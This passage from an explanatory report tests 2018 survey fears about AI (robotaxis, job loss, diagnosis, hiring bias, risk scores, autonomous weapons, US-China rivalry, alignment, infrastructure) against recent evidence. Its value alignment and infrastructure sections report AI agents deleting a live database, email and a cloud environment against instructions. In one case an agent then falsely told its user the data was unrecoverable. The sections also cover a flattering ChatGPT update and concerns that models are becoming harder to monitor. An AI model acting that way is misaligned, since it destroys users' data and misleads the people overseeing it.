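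School buses have been a more persistent problem. After its cars drove past stopped buses in Atlanta and Austin, Waymo said it had finished installing a fix by 17 November 2025. A year later, federal regulators opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after the date Waymo gave, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. A human also contributed to at least one incident. The NTSB, the federal crash investigator, describes a case in Austin in which a human assistant in Michigan answered "No" to a prompt from the car, which then passed the bus, as did five other vehicles.

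Deaths are too rare to compare Waymo reliably with human drivers. On the IIHS figures, average human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles, and Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a reliable comparison. A car can also be in a fatal crash without causing it. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that in Dallas in August 2026 another car hit a man, who was thrown against a Waymo in the opposite lane and died.

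Driverless cars fail the harm test, and that is very unlikely to change by the deadline. At their current crash rate, Waymo's cars would have to drive about 1.5 trillion miles, nearly half of what Americans drive in a year, to have a million injury crashes. A single bad crash, even a nonfatal one, could still shut down a company before June 2028, as happened to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi business, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023.

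### Job loss

The survey item was about guaranteeing a good standard of living to people who lose their jobs to automation. The US has no such guarantee. Unemployment insurance replaces part of a worker's wages, in most states for up to 26 weeks, whether or not automation caused the job loss. The nearest federal precedent, Trade Adjustment Assistance, helped people who had lost work to imports but stopped taking new applications in July 2022.

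It is harder to tell whether many people need such a guarantee. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, and they named AI as a possible cause. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

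The trend is a weak baseline because companies hired unusually many office workers during the pandemic and would probably have cut back anyway. In February, Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026) also listed the correction of that overhiring among the causes of the decline, along with streamlining and automation. To have removed a million jobs, AI would have to account for two-thirds of the 1.5 million gap, and no one has shown that it does. Most of the gap also consists of people whom companies never hired, who may be worse off but did not lose a job.

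*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, used payroll records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to track employment by age and occupation. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell 13% relative to the least exposed jobs after late 2022. There was no such fall among older workers in the same occupations. Rising interest rates could have slowed hiring generally, so the study also compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firms, and the gap remained. This is the best evidence that some people have lost work because of AI, but it can't rule out other causes that particularly affected junior office jobs, such as a surplus of computer science graduates.

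Studies of whole workforces have found much smaller effects. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. They ruled out average effects larger than about 1% two years after ChatGPT appeared. In the US, Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution found no clear disruption up to summer 2025. An average over all ages can hide a fall among the youngest workers, so these results do not contradict the payroll study. They are also dated, because AI agents have since become far more capable.

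Overall unemployment showed no sign of a crisis, at least up to the spring. Levanon (2026), an economist at the Burning Glass Institute, described the rate in March as "not high" except for some groups, notably young graduates, but also said that AI was starting to eliminate office jobs.

Job loss has not been shown to pass either test, although it is close to passing the test of reach, which would count jobs never created because of AI as well as jobs it ended. This could easily change by June 2028. A recession would give employers a reason to cut staff and a chance to replace them with software, though it would also make AI's share of the losses harder to measure. Better records would help with that, and a Senate bill from November 2025 would require large companies to report layoffs caused by AI. However, employers may blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway, or avoid mentioning it.

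### Diagnosis

Medicine is the only field on the list where researchers routinely assign people at random to AI or no AI, which gives them a baseline for comparison. The largest such trial, MASAI, screened about 106,000 women for breast cancer in Sweden. Under the ordinary procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk, sent most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas.

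Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under ordinary screening, and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. Finding more cancers is not necessarily better, since some would never have caused illness. Cancers that appear between one screening and the next are a better measure, because many of them were missed at the first screening. Gommers and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial gives good reason to believe that AI did not make screening worse.

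The trial tested one product in one country, with radiologists making the final decisions. By mid-2025 the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices in the US, had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, mostly for reading scans. Very few had been through a trial like this. Wong and colleagues (2021) checked an older, widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. The program missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all stays.

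Using AI may also make doctors perform worse without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they performed without AI afterwards. The study was not randomised and the doctors' workload rose over the same period, so the fall may have other causes, but it is large enough to justify a randomised trial.

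Patients also consult AI themselves. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health. In an experiment by Bean and colleagues (2026), chatbots working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of written medical scenarios. When 1,298 members of the British public used the same chatbots to work through the scenarios, they named one in fewer than 35% of cases and did no better than people without a chatbot. Chatbot users often left out important details or overlooked the right suggestion. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones are probably better at asking for missing details.

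Diagnosis passes the reach test even if only chatbots are counted. Harm is unproved, but the error rate would not have to be high to meet the threshold. One seriously harmful answer for every 40 of those daily users would be enough. Nobody systematically records what happens to people after they follow a chatbot's advice. Unless an insurer or health service links chatbot conversations to medical records before June 2028, the verdict will probably not change.

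### Hiring

Researchers test employers for bias by sending out applications that are identical except for the name, and the same method works on software at a much larger scale. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) had three language models rank more than 500 real résumés against job descriptions under names typical of different groups. The models favoured white-associated names over Black-associated ones in 85% of tests, and women's names over men's in only 11%. An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five commercial chatbots score about 361,000 invented résumés. Those models also gave Black men lower scores, but they favoured women. The score differences amounted to a gap of one to three percentage points in candidates' chances of getting through.

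The direction of the bias evidently depends on the model and how it is prompted, and neither experiment tested a complete hiring product in use by an employer. Human recruiters are biased too. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent 83,000 applications to large American companies and found that a distinctively Black name reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. AI screening may discriminate at about the same rate as human recruiters already did, though that would not lessen the harm to the applicants it wrongs.

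Mobley v. Workday could settle the matter. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, says he was turned down for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's hiring software. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let the age discrimination claim go forward on behalf of people aged 40 and over who had applied for jobs through the software since September 2020. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, so the group could include hundreds of millions of people. The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminates. Workday denies that it does and says that employers make the hiring decisions.

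If AI features had screened even one in a thousand of those applications, the total would exceed a million, so hiring bias passes the reach test. A rough calculation suggests it could plausibly pass the harm test too. If screening lowered Black men's chances by two percentage points, 50 million screened applications from them would produce a million unfair rejections, though fewer rejected people, since most apply many times. However, this calculation extrapolates from laboratory tests, and the harm test requires evidence from real applicants.

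Employers hold most of that evidence. New York City has required them to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but when Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers, they found audits from only 18. The law lets employers decide whether it covers them. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep records of automated hiring decisions for four years, and Illinois has banned discriminatory uses of AI in hiring since January 2026. But in April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group. Private lawsuits can continue, so Mobley is the most likely source of a change before the deadline. Many such cases end in a settlement, which would probably keep the most useful data out of public view.

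### Sentencing, parole and arrests

The criminal justice item concerned AI in sentencing and parole. In 2018 that mostly meant risk scores, which use a person's record and circumstances to estimate how likely they are to offend again. The best-known dispute was about a score called COMPAS. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what they did over the next two years.

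| Result in Broward County | Black defendants (%) | White defendants (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Charged with a new crime | 51 | 39 |
| Of those labelled higher risk, share charged again | 63 | 59 |
| Of those charged again, share labelled lower risk | 28 | 48 |
| Of those not charged again, share labelled higher risk | 45 | 23 |

ProPublica pointed to the last row: among people who stayed out of trouble, Black defendants were about twice as likely to have been labelled higher risk. The company behind COMPAS pointed to the second row, since a "higher risk" label meant roughly the same thing for both groups. Both were right about the numbers. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed that the four rows are tied together:

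false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Here the first three rows are p, v and m, and the last is the false alarm rate. For Black defendants this gives 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72, or 45%. If a score had the same v and m for both groups, their false alarm rates would still differ because their values of p differ. A score can be fair in all of these senses only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the score never errs. Also, p measures new charges rather than new crimes, so it partly reflects where the police look.

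Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied how risk scores affect sentencing in Virginia, where judges see a score before sentencing people for certain felonies. They found that defendants with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores received shorter ones, but found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges often overrode the score to be lenient with young defendants, who get especially high scores. Federal prisons use a score called PATTERN to help determine who can earn early release. A Justice Department review in 2021 found that it overestimated the risk of reoffending for many Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners. NPR reported in 2022 that errors in applying it had put about 14,000 people in the wrong risk category.

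Almost every state uses such scores somewhere in its courts, prisons or probation services, and about 3.7 million Americans are on probation or parole, so the challenge passes the reach test. This counts simple points systems as AI, as the survey item presumably did. Harm is unproved. Documented errors affect thousands of people, and to show more, researchers would need to know what a judge or parole board would have decided without the score.

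Arrests after false face-recognition matches fall outside the item's wording, but they are the clearest cases of AI harming innocent people in the justice system. The Washington Post had identified at least eight such arrests by January 2025. In one, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for carjacking in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. Most people in the known cases are Black. The true number of cases is certainly higher, because police often do not tell defendants that software identified them, but nothing suggests it is anywhere near a million. Eighteen months is probably too short for the kind of study of risk scores that could change this report's verdict.

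## Weapons, the US-China race and AI safety, judged from official documents, tests and expert forecasts

The evidence on the last four challenges is indirect, because some of the outcomes they describe have not happened and others happen on battlefields or in private conversations, where outsiders can't count them. Budgets, treaty texts and export rules show what governments have committed to, but not what their armies do in the field. Laboratory tests show what an AI system can do under conditions the testers chose. Forecasts show what well-informed people expect, but the best-known forecasts of AI catastrophe run to 2100, so nobody can check them yet.

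### Autonomous weapons

Respondents put the likelihood of the challenge from lethal autonomous weapons at 55% for the US and 62% worldwide. The survey described these weapons as cheap enough for armies and terrorists to use in large numbers.

Most of the "AI drones" in Ukraine still depend on a human operator. Typically a pilot flies the drone and picks the target, then software steers it over the last stretch, where jamming often cuts the radio link. In September the Ukrainian news agency УНН, in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), reported that AI helps drones navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming, but cannot yet fully replace the operator.

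The best-documented exception is a Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A small winged drone heading for a petrol station hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators who examined this wreck and several others believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to New York Times reporting relayed in Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). They found an Nvidia Jetson Orin module, a small computer sold for use in robots, and its object-recognition software was unencrypted and still readable (Katola, *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, 2026).

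This evidence is stronger than most battlefield claims because other experts could examine the same code. But Ukraine is a party to the war, and software in a wreck is better evidence of what the drone could do than of what its operator was doing at the time.

Ukrainian drones may have been the first to kill soldiers without a human deciding to attack. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, told New Scientist about a trial near Bakhmut roughly two years earlier, and Сизов (2026) relays the account in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник*. According to the developers, the drones lost contact with their operators on entering a set area, then searched for targets and attacked without a human decision. Ukrainians later found destroyed vehicles and dead Russian soldiers there. No operator had been watching, so the developers had to infer from the wreckage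 what the drones had done. A UN panel had the same difficulty in Libya. It reported in 2021 that militias had used Turkish drones programmed to attack without a data link, but did not establish that the drones had killed anyone in that mode.

According to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report in Newsday, activists say that armed drones have struck targets independently in some conflict zones but that armies have not widely adopted drones that do this. Campaigners for a ban have good reason to point out widespread use if they see it, so their statement is fairly strong evidence that it hasn't begun.

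A broader definition of autonomous weapons would give a different result. In 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that a system called Lavender had rated almost everyone in Gaza for likely links to militant groups and had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. They said officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. If such brief approvals don't count as human control, Lavender would have affected about two million people. But the survey item concerned weapons that attack without human control, and in these accounts people still ordered the strikes.

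As the item is worded, autonomous weapons pass neither the harm test nor the reach test, in the US or worldwide. They are far from passing the harm test. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, estimated in January 2026 that the war in Ukraine had left up to 1.8 million soldiers killed, wounded or missing. Machines would have to have chosen more than half of those people as targets for the war to pass. The result on the reach test could change much sooner, since either side could install cheap modules like the one from Zaporizhzhia in large numbers of drones before June 2028.

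A treaty is unlikely to prevent that, because the talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus and any one country can block them. Governments do broadly support a treaty. This year's UN resolution has the backing of 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. In September nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining the weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

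At the convention's review conference in Geneva in November, a clear majority at first backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how delegates weakened the text on the last night. At about two in the morning it still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and dropped the second phrase. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the Associated Press also reported that the conference ended without a commitment to binding rules. Further talks will run for two years, past the June 2028 deadline.

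US rules do not ban autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which leaves the military considerable discretion. That discretion became the subject of a public dispute in early 2026, when the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, for which it argued current models were too unreliable. Pentagon officials replied that they planned neither use and that a supplier should not set limits on the military beyond those in the law.

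In late February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might exploit. OpenAI then signed an agreement with the Pentagon that it said contained similar limits. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California blocked the government's measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. The dispute is good evidence that the Pentagon wants to keep the option of using such weapons, but it doesn't show that American forces have used them.

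Libya, Ukraine and Gaza are far from the US, and an American civilian would probably face such a weapon only in a terrorist attack or a much larger war. Respondents gave a higher figure for the world than for the US, and events so far support that.

### The US-China arms race

This item, at 60%, described both a race and a possible disaster. Respondents read that the US and China were investing billions in AI for weapons, surveillance, propaganda and cyber operations. They also read that the two countries might deploy systems they could not control, which could lead to a rapid, automated escalation involving nuclear weapons.

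The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems for 2026. In January, Hegseth issued a strategy memo telling the department to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than deploying AI with imperfect alignment, which is very close to what the survey item warned about. Chinese budgets are less informative, but contract notices provide some evidence. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that China's military awarded in 2023 and 2024, and found that the suppliers included civilian companies and universities as well as state-owned arms makers.

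Both governments also restrict what the other can buy. Since October 2022 the US has limited sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, partly to slow Chinese military AI. On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but exempts access through websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register sales of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

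Some of this looks more like trade policy than an arms race. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. A government that thought AI chips would decide a war would be unlikely to sell them to its main rival. China's draft likewise exempts technology that is already public, and its commerce ministry says that most AI will remain freely exportable. The two countries are plainly competing, but it is much harder to establish how far either has lowered its safety standards because of the other, which is the part of the race that would make an accident more likely.

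The escalation has not happened, so the evidence on it comes from simulations. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three commercial models play the leaders of nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. This is a good reason to keep such models away from nuclear decisions, but weaker evidence about real crises, because moves in a war game have no real consequences and no government is known to have given a model that authority.

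In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a statement of principle with no inspections, and it did not address AI that analyses warnings or recommends a response. A president with ten minutes to act on a machine's mistaken warning would still meet its terms, because the president would formally make the decision.

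The reach test is awkward to apply to an arms race, which has no users to count, but the military AI it produces does have users. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform offering commercial chatbots, to about three million staff and contractors. The arms race therefore passes the reach test but fails the harm test. The reach pass is the weakest on the list, because most of these people presumably use the platform for paperwork.

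A crisis over Taiwan could change the second verdict quickly. Diplomacy could reduce the danger, though probably not by much in eighteen months. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes the US and China, to seek a compact on human oversight of AI, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) in *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

### Value alignment

The value alignment item, also at 60%, described AI systems doing their jobs and unintentionally making decisions against their users' values, "such as physically harming people". This covers a program that ignores its owner's instructions, and arguably a chatbot that helps a distressed person do something they would otherwise have rejected. It doesn't cover AI that works as a criminal intends, such as the cyberattack tools discussed earlier.

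AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, have produced clear examples. In July 2025 an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who had told it to change nothing. It then wrongly told him the data could not be restored. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described an agent that began deleting her email even though she had told it to ask first. These failures closely match the item's wording, but the damage was small and mostly reversible.

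Chatbots reach far more people. In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered users, and withdrew it within days after finding that it also validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. This case passes the reach test because ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users and OpenAI itself judged that the model was behaving in ways it should not.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, and the company also faces more than a dozen private suits, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The complaints allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI points to its protections for young users. Causation will be hard to prove in many of these cases, because people often turn to chatbots when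 they are already in crisis, and a transcript can show a terrible answer without showing what the person would have done otherwise.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its more than 800 million weekly users, or over 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. In tests on difficult conversations of this kind, its newest model behaved as intended 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. If the remaining 9% applied to all 1.2 million people, about 100,000 would get a poor answer each week, and the total could pass a million within months. These figures make harm plausible, but it is unproved, because the test conversations were chosen to be hard, many of the same people presumably return week after week, and a poor answer does not necessarily injure anyone.

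A more distant worry is that advanced systems will pursue their own aims and cause a catastrophe. Anthropic claimed that this risk was low for its models as of July 2026. The evaluation group METR (2026) examined the claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

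METR's reasoning matters more than its conclusion, because capability is the part most likely to change by June 2028. Oversight may not keep up, as the UK AI Security Institute (2026) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the most advanced models are getting harder to supervise. The lawsuits, though, are more likely to lead to a new verdict on the harm test, because they could force OpenAI to disclose conversation records, which researchers could compare with medical records if courts allowed it.

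### Critical AI systems failure

This item, at 55%, covered AI failures in places such as power grids and hospitals that could kill a tenth of humanity, or about 830 million people today. Nothing close to that has happened.

Smaller infrastructure failures are common, but an unusual number occurred between 11 and 17 November 2026. Outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. Microsoft said that AI did not cause its outage.

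AI did play an indirect part in at least one outage. Organisations are hurrying to repair software flaws that AI has found, and hurried repairs can break things. The director of national intelligence blamed such repairs for the outage at the National Security Agency, in which no AI system failed. Ordinary software can also do great damage without AI. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world.

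A closer match came in December 2025, when an Amazon cloud service in part of China went down for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed an employee who had given the agent too much access. Both accounts can be true, since an agent can cause serious damage only if someone has given it enough access.

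Nong and colleagues (2025) found that 65% of American hospitals used predictive models, for example to identify patients likely to deteriorate, so the infrastructure item passes the reach test. In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners advised operators of industrial systems, which control physical equipment, to keep people in charge and not to let language models make safety decisions. This advice doesn't show what operators actually do. No one has documented an AI failure in infrastructure that harmed a million people, so the item fails the harm test, even if that test counts ordinary breakdowns and ignores the catastrophe.

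In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions, how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100, defined as killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median answer was 12% among specialists in AI risk and 2.1% among superforecasters.

The public survey asked about the decade ending in 2028, while the specialists' 12% and the superforecasters' 2.1% cover 2022 to 2100. If the risk were the same every year, those forecasts would amount to about 1.6% and 0.3% per decade. Most people who worry about AI expect the danger to grow as systems improve, so both groups' figures for the survey's decade would presumably be lower still. Even 1.6% falls in the survey's lowest band, "less than 5%".

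Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. This is between the two groups' figures of 2.1% and 12%, but it is not directly comparable with them because people could lose power permanently without anyone dying.

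These forecasts are old for the field, and the forecasters underestimated AI in at least one important respect. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI models reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Faster progress doesn't necessarily make the future more dangerous, but anyone whose low estimate of the danger depended on slow progress should now raise it.

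The public's 55% is compatible with these forecasts because the forecasters were asked about a fixed death toll by a fixed date, while most of the public were probably picturing something like a blackout. A serious blackout that investigators trace to an AI system is quite possible by June 2028. It could change the harm verdict for ordinary failures, but it would be very little evidence about whether the 12% or the 2.1% is more accurate.
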